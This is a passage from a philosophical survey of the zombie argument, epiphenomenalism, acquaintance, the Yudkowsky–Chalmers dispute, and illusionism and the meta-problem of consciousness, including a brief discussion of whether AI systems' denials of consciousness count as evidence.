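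Interactionists can reject step 2, and the physicist Avshalom Elitzur argued that they are right. In *Consciousness and the Incompleteness of the Physical Explanation of Behavior* (1989), he claimed that in at least one case we can't explain behaviour without giving consciousness a causal role. In his later paper, the case is our puzzlement about experience. People talk and write about how experience seems to differ from anything in the brain. Elitzur's explanation is that it does differ, and that they have noticed. If so, experience affects what they say, and closure is false. Otherwise they are mistaken, and brain scientists should eventually be able to find the cause of the mistake.

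Elitzur imagines a zombie version of Chalmers, whom he calls Charmless. Chalmers had suggested that a machine might be puzzled about its own perception, because it could tell that a tricycle was red without being able to say how it knew. Elitzur asks whether each of them can conceive of a duplicate of himself who lacks what puzzles him. Chalmers says yes. Elitzur argues that Charmless must say no, because he is puzzled about his direct perceptions, which the laws of physics guarantee any duplicate would have. Elitzur concludes that the two are puzzled about different things, so a physical explanation of Charmless's puzzlement would not explain Chalmers's.

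Elitzur's proof doesn't work. If closure holds, Charmless will say yes, because Chalmers says yes and their brains do the same things. The laws of physics may guarantee that Charmless's duplicate has the same perceptions, but Charmless may be unable to see that they do, just as someone who knows no chemistry might say that she can conceive of water without hydrogen. Elitzur assumes that Charmless would recognise the guarantee and so answer differently from Chalmers, but he needed to prove that their answers would differ.

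Elitzur also proposes a test for a computer that can pass as human and wasn't programmed to sound puzzled. Someone asks it what red is. He counts it as a zombie if it describes only wavelengths and circuits, and as having experiences if it adds that there is something about its own red that it can't communicate. But its engineers could presumably trace that remark through its circuits like any other output. They would then have a complete physical explanation of the remark, and Elitzur would lose his reason for crediting the computer with experience. Still, it is fair to ask physicalists where the puzzlement comes from, and philosophers who regard experience as an illusion have since tried to answer.

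Elitzur calls himself a reluctant dualist because he thinks his conclusion conflicts with the conservation of energy and momentum. He doesn't expect quantum randomness to remove the conflict. If experience influenced the brain randomly, a bitter taste would not make anyone more likely to say "bitter". If the influence were systematic, it would impose order on a disordered process, which requires energy according to thermodynamics.

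In 1996 Chalmers thought interactionism would help little here, for the reason he gave against Eccles's psychons. If a non-physical mind could act on neurons without feeling anything, the woman could imagine a twin with such a mind and ask how she knows she isn't like that. If the feeling itself acts on the neurons, she could dismiss this twin as impossible.

### Acquaintance

Chalmers replied to the argument in 1996 by rejecting step 4. He holds that acquaintance, our direct relation to our own experiences, makes the woman's experience part of her evidence. Her twin has no such evidence, so her belief can be justified while her twin's is not, even though the same brain process occurs in both.

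Chalmers considered resting her justification on a reliable connection between experience and belief, but decided this was too weak, because even a reliable connection might fail on a particular occasion. She would then believe she was having an experience when she wasn't, and Chalmers thinks she can rule this out with certainty. He points out that philosophers who invent sceptical stories, in which we are wrong about almost everything, nearly always leave our experiences as they are. The certainty applies only to the present. In a reply to Noa Latham, Chalmers says we can't be certain that our experience hasn't changed radically in the very recent past, any more than we can be certain that the world wasn't created a moment ago.

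Bayne (2001), in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments*, argues that acquaintance doesn't provide this certainty either. As Chalmers presents the objection, someone who isn't paying attention can be acquainted with an experience and still be unsure about it. To be certain, she must also be attentive and free of confusion, and she can't be certain that she is. So the appeal to acquaintance seems to have the same weakness as the appeal to reliability.

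Chalmers answers that if a reliable connection fails, there may be no experience at all, whereas if the woman's attention fails, she still has the experience but her belief about it is less secure. So her doubts about her attention give her no reason to doubt that she is having an experience. He also denies that being certain of something requires being certain of whatever makes one certain. That seems right, since a child can be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 without being certain that she is thinking clearly. But he takes for granted that acquaintance can rule out the absence of experience, and a doubter will ask how the woman can tell that she is acquainted with anything.

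### Zombies with asterisks

In *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) argues that no answer a woman gives will distinguish her from her zombie twin. When he writes about zombies, he puts an asterisk before every word that might suggest real thought or feeling, so the twin has asterisked pains, beliefs and certainty. The twin can offer a copy of any evidence or reasoning the woman uses to show that she has experience. It can even appeal to acquaintance, and will be just as sure as she is that the appeal succeeds.

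McDermott imagines a visitor who tells a zombie that it has no inner life. The zombie asks whether colours would be more vibrant and food would taste better if it were like the visitor. The visitor has to say no, because everything would seem to the zombie exactly as it "seems" now. McDermott also quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who wrote in 2003 that of course you know you are not a zombie, but that it is hard to see how. You can be aware of the coffee, the cup and the pain in your hand, but you can't learn from any of them that you are aware of it.

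McDermott concludes that the idea of a zombie, fully worked out, is just the idea of a person. As a comparison, he describes a community who think dollar bills have an intrinsic value besides the value people give them. They might try to imagine a world where dollars lack this value but everyone still earns, spends and covets them. McDermott thinks neither that world nor the zombie's would be missing anything.

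The comparison is persuasive about money, because a dollar's value plausibly consists in how people treat it. Chalmers denies that experience is like that, and the example gives him no reason to think otherwise. The twin can say whatever the woman says without it being true of the twin, just as two suspects can both claim, in the same words, to have been at the cinema when only one of them was.

McDermott's point is stronger as a challenge to what the woman can show. We believe the honest suspect partly because we think her description of the film comes from having seen it. If she would have given the same description without leaving home, her description is no evidence that she went. On Chalmers's view, the woman doesn't need to rely on her own words, because she has the experience itself. But if epiphenomenalism is true, she would have said the same things without the experience, including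 everything she says in defence of acquaintance.

### Beliefs that contain experience

By 2003, Chalmers regarded his earlier discussion as "at best suboptimal". He still thought acquaintance could answer the argument, but now preferred to reject step 2. The twin utters the same words as the woman, but Chalmers denies that it has the same belief.

Chalmers's reason comes from a theory about how people think about their own experiences. When Mary leaves her black-and-white room and sees a tomato, she can think of her new experience as the kind that red things usually cause in people, or as the kind they cause in her. She can also think of it as "this experience", whatever it is like. None of these thoughts captures what she has learned. He compares her to Jack, whose friend Jill shows him her favourite shape. Jack can think "her favourite is this shape" no matter what she shows him. If it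 is a circle, he also learns that this shape is a circle, which is a substantial discovery. To make a similar discovery, Mary needs a concept that picks out her experience by what it is like.

Chalmers argues that when Mary forms this concept by attending to the experience, the experience becomes part of the concept, and so part of what she believes. If her twin had inverted colours, the twin's concept would contain a different experience, and she would have a different belief. A zombie Mary has no experience to form the concept from, so her belief is either false or has no content. Chalmers thinks that the general concept of experience is probably empty in a zombie too, so even "I am conscious" does not express the same belief when a zombie says it.

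A belief of this kind can't be mistaken, because the experience that gives it its content also makes it true. That doesn't make it justified. Someone who guesses a mathematical theorem, for example, has a belief that couldn't have been false but no good reason to hold it. Chalmers therefore needs acquaintance to supply the justification. He adds that a belief is more closely connected to its parts than to its causes, so if a causal connection can support knowledge, a connection to a part can too.

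Chalmers also uses the theory to argue that acquaintance exists. A woman can't make a height part of a thought in the way she can an experience. If something two metres tall looks one metre tall to her, looking gives her the idea of a one-metre height, so her thought depends on how tall the thing looks rather than how tall it is. Chalmers infers that we have a special relation to our experiences that we don't have to heights, ages or chemical properties.

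McGinn argues in *Believing Zombies* that zombies can't believe they are conscious. Beliefs need reasons, and the only good reason to believe one is conscious is that one seems to be. But anything that seems to itself to be conscious is already conscious. The argument is convincing if "seem" refers to a feeling. If it only means that something in the brain inclines a creature to say it is conscious, a zombie can seem conscious to itself without having any experience.

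If the belief contains the experience, step 2 is false. But the woman and her twin still share the phenomenal judgment behind their words, and we can ask why she should trust that judgment. Chalmers can answer that her knowledge depends on her belief, which, unlike the judgment, contains the experience. If she is an epiphenomenalist, though, she has to accept that the experience has no effect on anything she says or writes.

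### A person made of experience

Kirk's argument also counts against this theory, because he thought epiphenomenalists couldn't explain how anyone can think about experiences at all. In a 2008 version, tiny electrical currents in the brain replace the pictures on Zob's feet. The currents match the brain's activity but don't affect it, and we could never notice them.

Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, replies that Kirk has combined a non-physical view of experience with a physical view of the person who has it. If the woman is a body and her beliefs are brain states, then a non-physical taste is as far outside her as the currents are. Yetter-Chappell thinks an epiphenomenalist should instead say that people are conscious subjects, and that both they and their beliefs and desires are made up at least partly of experiences. When the woman notices an itch, the itch is part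 of her noticing, which is part of her, so she doesn't need a causal link to the itch to notice it.

This explains why the currents are different. Unlike an experience, a current can exist without somebody to have it. Treating the woman's mind and the currents as parts of a single object wouldn't give her special knowledge of the currents, just as treating her mind and the Eiffel Tower that way wouldn't give her special knowledge of the tower. Yetter-Chappell concludes that zombies have no beliefs, only the brain processes that accompany beliefs in us. She also denies that the same process produces the woman's belief and the twin's supposed belief, because the laws that link brains to experience play a part only in the woman's case.

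Epiphenomenalists who accept this account have to give up some ordinary ideas about memory and speech. The trace stored in the woman's brain was left by the brain activity that caused yesterday's toothache, not by the toothache itself, and today her brain uses that trace to produce a similar experience. When she says that the tea is ready, her brain causes both her conscious thought and her words, and the words then lead the listener's brain to produce a matching thought. They can still understand each other, but nobody says anything because of a conscious thought. Yetter-Chappell doesn't expect everyone to like this account, and claims only that it is consistent and that epiphenomenalists have good reasons to accept it.

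She also admits that we are lucky to have true beliefs about what our experiences are like. When the woman thinks that pleasure feels good, physical causes give the thought its structure, and the laws linking brains to experience supply the pleasure. Under different laws, the same brain process might have supplied pain, and she would have thought that pain feels good. Simpler thoughts, such as "I feel cold", would remain true even if the laws changed so that the woman felt hot, because the new feeling would replace the old one in her thought.

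Yetter-Chappell says this shows that we could have been wrong, not that we might actually be wrong. When the woman judges that her pain is bad, its badness is present in her mind as part of her evidence. Chalmers gives Latham a similar answer about people whose pleasures and pains are swapped. Their beliefs aren't related to their experiences in the right way, but ours may be. To explain why our beliefs match, Yetter-Chappell suggests that a benevolent God may have chosen the laws, or that laws that allow true beliefs are more likely to begin with. Otherwise, we may just have to consider ourselves lucky. It is still troubling that people under the unlucky laws would be just as confident, because their brains would keep them from attending to how bad their pain is.

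Yetter-Chappell grants that the truth of dualism did not cause her to be a dualist. Her twin publishes the same paper in a world where physicalism is true. She can reply that the twin's case for dualism fails because the twin has no experiences, whereas she knows by acquaintance that she has them. This reply is consistent, but if epiphenomenalism is true, her knowledge of her own experience did not influence what she wrote.

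## Yudkowsky's dispute with Chalmers, 2008 to 2023

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers accepted that one could explain everything he wrote about experience without mentioning experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, thought this was reason enough to give up the theory that led to it. In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), he praised Chalmers for laying out the problem clearly but was baffled that Chalmers accepted the conclusion. Chalmers replied that Yudkowsky had attacked the wrong target, and people were still arguing about who was right in 2023.

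### Catching the listener

Yudkowsky suspects that zombies seem possible because people think of experience as a silent listener. Suppose a woman opens the refrigerator and thinks "I'm out of orange juice". Her brain probably represents the sound of these words much as it would if someone else had said them. The same thing happens in her zombie twin's brain, but nobody is there to hear the words. If the listener only listens, it is easy to imagine removing it without changing anything else.

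But the woman can also close her eyes, turn her attention to the listener, and notice that she is aware of her own thoughts. A moment later the voice in her head says "I am aware that I am aware", and she can say this aloud. Yudkowsky calls this "the listener caught in the act of listening". If that is what happened, the listener also affected her inner voice and then her lips.

He compares experience to a black box that aliens leave as a gift. The box's owner concludes that it has no effects because it doesn't turn lead into gold or boil water, but he can see it and feel its weight, and those are effects. The aliens also left a second box that really has no effects, and the owner doesn't know it is in his living room.

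Shoemaker had made much the same point in 1975, arguing that we could not know how our pains feel if that feeling made no difference to what we believe. An epiphenomenalist can answer that one brain process causes both the woman's awareness and, a moment later, her words. Yudkowsky admits that such answers exist, but he seems right to say that they take cleverness, so the argument for the zombie world can no longer rely on the simple picture of a listener.

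Yudkowsky thinks philosophers are really moved by another intuition, that no number of atoms could add up to the redness of red. But this intuition doesn't support epiphenomenalism, because someone who felt sure of it could believe, as Descartes did, in a non-physical mind that makes people talk about redness. Yudkowsky doesn't accept Descartes's view, but he finds it simpler than the view that redness exists but something else makes us talk about it.

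### The outer Chalmers

Chalmers says that acquaintance with his experiences justifies his beliefs about them. He adds that the question is whether he is justified, not whether his brain is, because there is more to him than his brain. Yudkowsky replies that Chalmers typed this answer and that, if causal closure holds, physical causes were enough to move his fingers.

Yudkowsky calls the physical system that did the typing, including the voice in Chalmers's head, the "outer Chalmers". The inner Chalmers has experiences and knows that he has them, but cannot influence the outer one. The outer Chalmers would write that there is an inner Chalmers even in a zombie world, so he has no valid reason for writing it and only happens to be right.

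Yudkowsky wanted a theory of belief that he could use to design a self-modifying AI. Suppose such a machine has a part that records "the front door is open" whenever a sensor in the hall gets cold. The machine discovers that the cold usually comes from a draughty window, so the belief is usually false. It should rewrite itself to stop forming the belief from that sensor reading. A reflectively coherent mind, in Yudkowsky's sense, has no parts that it would reject after inspecting them.

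In *Zombie Responses*, written the next day, he added the condition that the machine has to judge each part by how reliably it works, not by whether the part's conclusions agree with the machine's other beliefs. Suppose a part of the machine that counts sheep adds two and two and gets five. If the machine also believes that two and two are five, it could see that the part is faulty but decide that it is right by coincidence and keep it.

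Yudkowsky then has the machine inspect the outer Chalmers, or itself if it holds the same belief. The machine traces every step that leads to the claim that there is an inner self with no physical effects, and finds that none of them depends on whether that self exists. Yudkowsky concludes that at least one step must be unreliable and that the machine should drop the belief. Physicalists and interactionists don't face this problem, because on their views the machine would find experience among the causes of what people say about it.

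The test doesn't quite show what he claims. The machine discovered that its sensor was misleading by checking the door, but it can't check an experience that has no effects, so it can't find a case in which the belief was false. If the laws of nature link brains to experience as epiphenomenalists think, the belief has been true whenever a person has held it. The machine can discover only that it has no evidence that this part of itself works.

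That is still a serious fault. Yudkowsky wants the machine to have a testable theory of how it comes to have accurate beliefs, and an epiphenomenalist can't provide one for beliefs about experience. A careful designer would probably agree with him, since a machine that kept every belief nobody could check might keep a lot of nonsense.

### How much a report is worth

Yudkowsky thinks of evidence as something that helps us tell hypotheses apart, and a calculation shows what this means for the outer Chalmers. Suppose an interviewer wonders whether a stranger has experience, and the stranger says "I am conscious". By Bayes's theorem, she should multiply her earlier odds that the stranger has experience by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a conscious person would say this divided by the probability that a being without experience would.

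If the stranger is either a conscious person or that person's zombie twin, the ratio is 1. If the person would say it 95% of the time, so would the twin, and the report doesn't help tell them apart. If the alternative is instead a machine that would say it only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.05, or 19.

| Probability of experience before the report | After it, if the ratio is 1 | After it, if the ratio is 19 |
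|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.4% |

In the second row, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%.

With a ratio of 1, the stranger's words are no evidence that he is conscious. A whole book about his experiences wouldn't be either, because his twin would write the same book. This doesn't make it likely that he is a zombie, since the interviewer may have other reasons to think he is conscious, for example that our laws of nature rule zombies out.

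The same reasoning seems to apply when the woman with the coffee asks whether she is conscious. If her only evidence is that she is inclined to say so, the ratio is still 1, because her twin has the same inclination. Chalmers thinks her evidence is instead the bitter taste itself, with which she is acquainted. The probability that a zombie would experience that taste is zero, so the taste rules out her being one.

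The calculation can't settle what her evidence is. But her readers have only her words, and for them the ratio is still 1.

### Chappell's objections

The philosopher Richard Chappell defended the zombie argument against Yudkowsky, who answered him in *Zombie Responses*. They first disagreed about the word "conceivable". Yudkowsky had warned that a claim can seem conceivable just because nobody has noticed the problem with it. For example, "All odd numbers are prime" may seem conceivable to someone who has tried only 3, 5 and 7. Chappell said that philosophers would call such a claim "apparently conceivable" and keep "conceivable" for something stronger. Philosophers already made this distinction, and Chalmers had offered arguments that zombies are conceivable in the stronger sense. But Yudkowsky was right that picturing a zombie shows only that zombies are apparently conceivable.

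Chappell also complained that Yudkowsky had shown only that the zombie world was strange, not that it was contradictory. In reply, Yudkowsky set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The zombie world contains every cause of anything observable in our world, including whatever makes people say that they are aware.
2. When a person attends to her own awareness, her inner voice soon says so, and she can then say it aloud.
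3. So her awareness seems to cause what her inner voice says, and her inner voice can cause her to speak.
4. If the word "consciousness" means anything, it refers to this awareness, or to whatever makes her say she has it.
5. So the zombie world contains consciousness.
6. By definition, the zombie world doesn't contain consciousness.
7. Step 3 is probably true, so the zombie world is probably logically impossible.

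An interactionist would reject step 1, because she thinks the zombie world only has to match ours physically. Step 4 is also a problem. If "consciousness" just meant whatever makes people talk about consciousness, no physical duplicate of our world could lack it. But Chalmers would say that this changes the subject, since we could still ask whether that cause feels like anything.

Yudkowsky avoids such a definition. He compares consciousness to water, whose nature we had to discover, and says it is an empirical fact that nobody could remove consciousness without moving atoms. If this is an empirical fact, reasoning alone doesn't rule zombies out. Chappell had classified him as a type-A materialist, one who denies that zombies are conceivable, but this argument is closer to type-B materialism. Chalmers's reply to the comparison with water therefore applies to it.

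Yudkowsky had called it a miracle that the outer Chalmers's words are true. Chappell answered that a law of nature guarantees the match. Yudkowsky replied that the law is itself the problem, because an epiphenomenalist has to assume that experience exists, that something unrelated to it makes people talk about it, and that a law makes the talk match the experience. Each extra assumption makes the theory less probable. This is a good reason to prefer interactionism to epiphenomenalism. It supports physicalism only if the zombie argument fails, since otherwise physicalism is false however simple it is.

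Chappell's last objection was that the outer Chalmers doesn't believe anything and only makes noises, which are no more justified or unjustified than a bird's chirps. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that draws a map of Texas and another that flies there and chirps "True" or "False" as it compares the map with the roads. The map can be accurate even if neither machine has any experience. He adds that these machines would chirp "False" at Chalmers's belief in an inner self with no effects. The machines can check roads, but they couldn't detect such a self whether or not it existed, so they would have no grounds for either answer.

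### Do zombies require epiphenomenalism?

Chalmers posted a short reply after someone e-mailed him about the discussion. He said that Yudkowsky had presented his arguments as a case against the possibility of zombies, but that they were really arguments against epiphenomenalism, "a much easier target". Chalmers thinks zombies are possible but doesn't endorse epiphenomenalism. He knew of no watertight argument against it, but said that if there were one, the zombie argument would still leave interactionism and Russellian monism as options.

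Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "epiphenomenalism" was the standard name for the view that people infer from the possibility of zombies. He left that remark out of a shorter version in 2016. But *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023) quotes him telling Chalmers that epiphenomenalism and the possibility of zombies imply each other. He argued that a zombie world has to contain every cause of a neuron's firing. If experience is one of those causes, a world without experience is missing a cause, and its zombies would write papers about consciousness "for literally no reason". Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who imagines such a world hasn't imagined it fully.

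In a 2023 post, the pseudonymous blogger Omnizoid replies with a story about a spirit called Casper. Casper has no body, but every thousand years he wishes a planet away and it vanishes. We can imagine a world without Casper where the same planets vanish at the same times because of an extra law of nature. Just removing Casper from his own world wouldn't produce this one, but the zombie argument needs only a possible world that matches ours physically and has no experience.

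Yudkowsky responded in the comments on another copy of the post. He said he had never thought that philosophers openly claim to prove epiphenomenalism with zombies. He thought they were confused about what the thought experiment shows. He quoted the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says that zombies must be subject to causal closure. He argued that if a zombie contains all the causes of its behaviour, whatever it lacks can't be a cause of what we say about consciousness.

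This doesn't follow. Causal closure in the zombie world means that physical causes are enough to produce what the zombies do, not that the same causes produce what we do. An extra physical law might do in the twin's brain what the bitter taste does in the woman's, as in the world without Casper. According to the same encyclopedia entry, people who believe zombies are possible can be interactionists.

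With the extra law, the twin no longer lives under exactly the same laws of physics as the woman. An interactionist who wants to keep the laws the same can instead propose a zombie world where the neurons fire without a cause, which still counts against physicalism.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, also commenting on the post, tried to show that interactionism leads back to epiphenomenalism. If an extra law could produce the physical effects that the interactionist attributes to experience, he suggested, we could suppose that the real world has that law and then add experience as a by-product. Every physical event would be the same as in the interactionist's world, but experience would have no effects.

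Byrnes has described a different world from the interactionist's, though, because in his the law makes the woman say "bitter" and the taste has no effect. Physical events are the same in both worlds, so the interactionist can't use them to show that we live in hers. But she can say that a law which moves neurons exactly as a taste would needlessly duplicates the taste. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about epiphenomenalism.

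Byrnes's other argument is more successful. If he writes, correctly and not by luck, that his wristwatch is black, then the watch must be among the causes of the sentence. Light bounced off it and reached somebody's eye or a camera. In the same way, he argues, if Chalmers writes, correctly and not by luck, that he is conscious, then consciousness must be among the causes of what he writes. Byrnes thinks that if scientists managed to explain everything Chalmers writes from the laws of physics, this would rule out zombies, whether one is an interactionist, an epiphenomenalist or a Russellian monist.

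Such an explanation would refute interactionism, and the example of the watch would then count heavily against epiphenomenalism. An epiphenomenalist could reply that her belief in her own experience is reliable even though experience doesn't cause it, just as a barometer reliably predicts rain even though the rain doesn't cause its reading. The explanation wouldn't refute Russellian monism, because the intrinsic nature of matter would be among the causes of Chalmers's sentence even if it weren't part of the physical explanation.

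Chalmers is therefore right that the possibility of zombies doesn't imply epiphenomenalism. One commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought Yudkowsky's mistake was subtle, because many philosophers do infer epiphenomenalism from the possibility of zombies by adding plausible assumptions, mainly that causal closure holds in our world. Anyone who accepts causal closure, believes that zombies are possible and rejects Russellian monism still has to answer Yudkowsky's argument.

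### A switch across the room

In *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* (2008), Yudkowsky extended his argument to changes that do move some atoms. Suppose a man says he has a switch that will end your consciousness without affecting your brain. Yudkowsky thinks you should not believe him, because after he flips it you will still talk about consciousness for the same reasons as before.

The switch does affect your brain slightly, because everything with mass exerts gravity. Yudkowsky calculates that a one-gram switch ten metres away accelerates you by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second per second. In one second, that would change your speed by about half the width of a neutron per second. The random motion of the molecules in a warm brain is vastly greater. By an extraordinary coincidence, the pull could still make one neuron fire early and eventually cause a fatal seizure. Under the principle,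 you therefore shouldn't expect a change to end your consciousness if it barely affects the causes of your talk about consciousness, though you can't be certain that it won't.

This is sensible advice, but an epiphenomenalist would give it too. She thinks brain states produce experience, and the switch barely changes those states. Her agreement therefore doesn't support Yudkowsky's reason for the advice, which is that experience causes us to talk about it.

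In his other, harder example, a character called Albert proposes to replace each of Bernice's neurons with a tiny robot that sends the same signals. Bernice says this would kill her, and that the robots would go on talking about consciousness without being conscious. Yudkowsky sides with Albert but puts off giving his full reasons. The principle doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because we first have to know whether robots that send the same signals but are made of different material count as the same cause of Bernice's words. Block's hollow-headed body shows that the same words can come from a very different cause, though its little man and his table are much less like a brain than Albert's robots are.

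### What zombies would say about red

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander questioned another part of Yudkowsky's case in *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* (2023). According to a summary he quotes, Yudkowsky thinks it extraordinarily unlikely that beings without experience would talk about having it. Physical duplicates of people would do so by definition, so Alexander instead imagines zombies with all of our abilities and, without assuming that they say they are conscious, tries to work out what they would say.

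Like people, these zombies can report only some of what goes on in their minds. Someone who sees the words PARIS IN THE THE SPRINGTIME may miss the second "the", because the part of her mind that speaks gets a tidied-up version. If a zombie is shown a rose and asked how it knows that the rose is red, Alexander thinks it would say that it received some visual information and could tell from this that the rose was red. It couldn't describe the receptors in its eyes, since most people can't describe theirs. It also wouldn't say that its mouth had simply moved by itself, because it can tell deliberate speech from a spasm, as people can.

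The zombie can also sketch the rose, so the information must be detailed, and is probably laid out like a picture. Alexander concludes that each point in the picture must give the zombie an immediate sense of the right colour, which it can't break down any further. Numerical colour codes wouldn't be enough, because nobody can look at a grid of them and say what it shows within a tenth of a second. He finds it hard to see how the zombie's description of its sense of colour would differ from a person's description of the redness of red.

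Vision could be fast even if the brain uses numerical codes. People are slow with a printed grid of numbers because they have to read the digits, but a digital camera processes the same numbers very quickly. Alexander's argument requires only that the part of the zombie that speaks receives the colour rather than the code. The zombie would then say that it can see the rose is red but can't explain how, much as Chalmers had suggested about a machine looking at a red tricycle. It would take a further step for the zombie to say that red feels like something, or that no physical description could capture the feeling.

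If Alexander is right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 even for beings that aren't our physical duplicates. He isn't sure which theory this helps. It helps epiphenomenalists, who need a physical explanation of why people talk about experience, but they still have to accept as a coincidence that people actually have the experiences they talk about. It may help illusionists most, though he thinks they still can't explain why it seems so obvious that we have experiences.

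Many AI systems say that they are not conscious, and Kim (2025), in *The Epistemic Asymmetry of Consciousness Self-Reports*, argues that no such denial can come from a valid self-judgment. Kim's first premise is that a system can validly judge whether it is conscious only if it has direct first-person access to its experience. The second is that anything with such access is conscious. A valid denial would have to be true, but only a conscious system could make it, so it would also be false. Kim infers that denials have no value as evidence, whereas a claim to be conscious might be valid, although it proves nothing by itself. The argument depends on the first premise, which excludes knowledge by inference. A man blind from birth can learn that he has no visual experiences from doctors and from what sighted people can do, without looking inward. A machine might likewise infer that it has no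 experience from its own design and a well-supported theory of consciousness. A denial can also be evidence even if the system has no insight into itself. If 90% of unconscious systems and 10% of conscious ones denied being conscious, an unconscious system would be nine times as likely to deny it as a conscious one, so a denial would be evidence that the system was unconscious. If engineers trained every system to deny being conscious, a denial would not be evidence either way.

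## Explaining belief in consciousness without consciousness, 2016 to 2026

If Alexander is right about his zombies, a scientist could explain why they talk about the redness of red without supposing that they feel anything. Illusionists think the same is true of people. In their view, the woman with the coffee has no felt taste of bitterness. Her brain detects certain chemicals, classes them as bitter and prepares her to push the cup away. It also leads her to judge, wrongly, that tasting involves something more. Keith Frankish gave illusionism its name in 2016, though Dennett had defended such a view for decades.

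*The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism* (Maung, 2023) describes Dennett's comparison of experience to a computer screen. The screen seems to contain folders that a user can open and move around, but the machine contains only circuits and software that produce pictures of folders. According to Frankish's summary in *Not Disillusioned*, Jay Garfield thinks that people mistake properties of the things they perceive for properties of their own senses. In this way, the woman might mistake the coffee's bitterness for a feature of her tasting it.

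A thorough illusionist says that all our judgments about experience are false, and that we make them without having the experiences they describe. Many philosophers object that an illusion is itself an experience, so experience can't be an illusion. That would refute someone who thought it felt as if we had experiences when we had none, but "seems" can report a judgment rather than a feeling. Someone who says it seems incredible that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are stars in the observable universe is reporting a judgment. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, rejects illusionism but agrees that it is coherent. He gives an example of a false judgment about experience: people tend to think they see fine detail across their whole field of vision, when they don't. They can make this judgment without having any further experience of detail at the edges.

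Most illusionists don't go so far. Weak illusionists accept that people have experiences but say that these lack some feature they seem to have, such as being non-physical. Strong illusionists say that there are no experiences. Chalmers argues that only the strong view gets rid of the puzzle, because if the woman's pain is real but physical, one can still ask why that process in her brain hurts. A physicalist may reply that pain just is the process, but that reply relies on an identity, as Hill and McLaughlin's did, and the idea of an illusion adds little to it.

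### The meta-problem

Chalmers gave the name "the hard problem of consciousness" to the question of why and how brain processes give rise to experience. The "easy" problems are about what the brain does, such as how it learns, remembers and produces speech. They may take centuries to solve, but scientists know they are looking for a mechanism that does these things. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Saying "I can't see how this could be physical" is behaviour, so the meta-problem is technically one of the easy ones.

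Several judgments need explaining. People judge that experience is hard to explain, that it isn't physical, that Mary learns something when she sees red, and that zombies are possible. It is unclear how common these judgments are outside philosophy. In 2018, Chalmers knew of no experiment on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery found in 2010 that people are much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain, and inferred that most people have no single idea of experience covering both. Chalmers thinks a simpler explanation is that "see" can just mean detecting something, while "pain" usually means a feeling.

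His own tentative solution is that the brain has a simplified model of its own activity. A complete record of what the woman's neurons do as she looks at a tomato would be enormous and of little use to her. A simpler model might represent only that she is aware of red, treating red as a quality with no parts and her awareness as a direct relation to it. If her speech depends on this model, she will say that she is directly aware of a simple quality. She will also be unable to see how neurons could produce it, because the model leaves the neurons out.

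Physicalists who believe in experience have to explain these judgments too. David Papineau, in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), welcomed the project but denied that the gap between our physical concepts and our concepts of experience could explain the judgments. His denial seems right as far as it goes. People once had separate concepts of the evening star and the morning star, but they didn't feel it was impossible for the two to be one planet.

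The meta-problem also provides a test for theories of experience. If a theory says that experience depends on some process, that process should help explain why people talk about experience. Some theorists connect experience with the collapse of the quantum wave function, in which one of several possible outcomes becomes actual. But if a person says "I am conscious" in most of the possible outcomes, then whatever explains those words was probably present before the collapse. The test also raises a problem for functionalists who think that words such as "pain" simply mean states with certain causal roles. Thomas Nagel complained in 1970 that such a theory makes it a mystery why anybody ever worried about other people's minds, since finding out what causal roles their states play isn't especially puzzling.

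### The debunking argument

Suppose scientists solve the meta-problem, and their explanation never mentions experience. Chalmers considers what an illusionist could make of this. With the reasoning about luck spelled out, the argument runs:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about experience that is independent of experience.
2. If so, those beliefs are true only by luck, if they are true at all.
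3. A belief that is true only by luck, if at all, is not justified.
4. So our beliefs about experience are not justified.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it challenges a belief by explaining its origin. Unlike the argument from the zombie twin, it doesn't require zombies to be possible.

People have argued in the same way against belief in gods. Suppose a man hears a god in the thunder, and psychologists show that he does so because humans tend to hear living things in strange noises, a tendency that helped their ancestors avoid predators. He would have believed in the god whether or not it existed. This doesn't prove that there is no god, but if he has no other evidence, he should stop being confident that there is one.

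Maung likewise argues that an account of how people come to believe in experience threatens their justification for the belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. Concluding that it is false would commit the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin. He adds that a newborn baby may feel things before it can form beliefs about its feelings. In that case there is no belief to explain away, but we can still ask whether the baby has experiences.

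Maung's other example is a white box under a lamp whose light slowly turns from white to red. A man watching the box judges throughout that it is white, though the way it looks to him changes. Maung concludes that experience can change while judgment stays the same. An illusionist could say that the man makes two judgments, one about the box and another about how it looks, and that only the second changes. The example of the baby will not trouble her much either, because she thinks our reasons for crediting babies with experience come from our mistaken beliefs about ourselves.

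Maung is right about what the argument shows, but this is limited comfort for anyone who believes in experience. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could justify our confidence in experience once we had explained away all our intuitions about it. He thinks an answer would require extravagant metaphysics, and that it is much simpler to accept that nothing is left to explain. Similarly, the man who heard a god in the thunder can't rule the god out, but he has lost his only reason to believe in it.

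### Tables and brains

Chalmers replied to the 39 commentaries on his article in three further articles, including *How can we solve the meta-problem of consciousness?* (2020) and *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020). He had already given several answers to the debunking argument in the original article, one of which is that the word "independent" is too broad.

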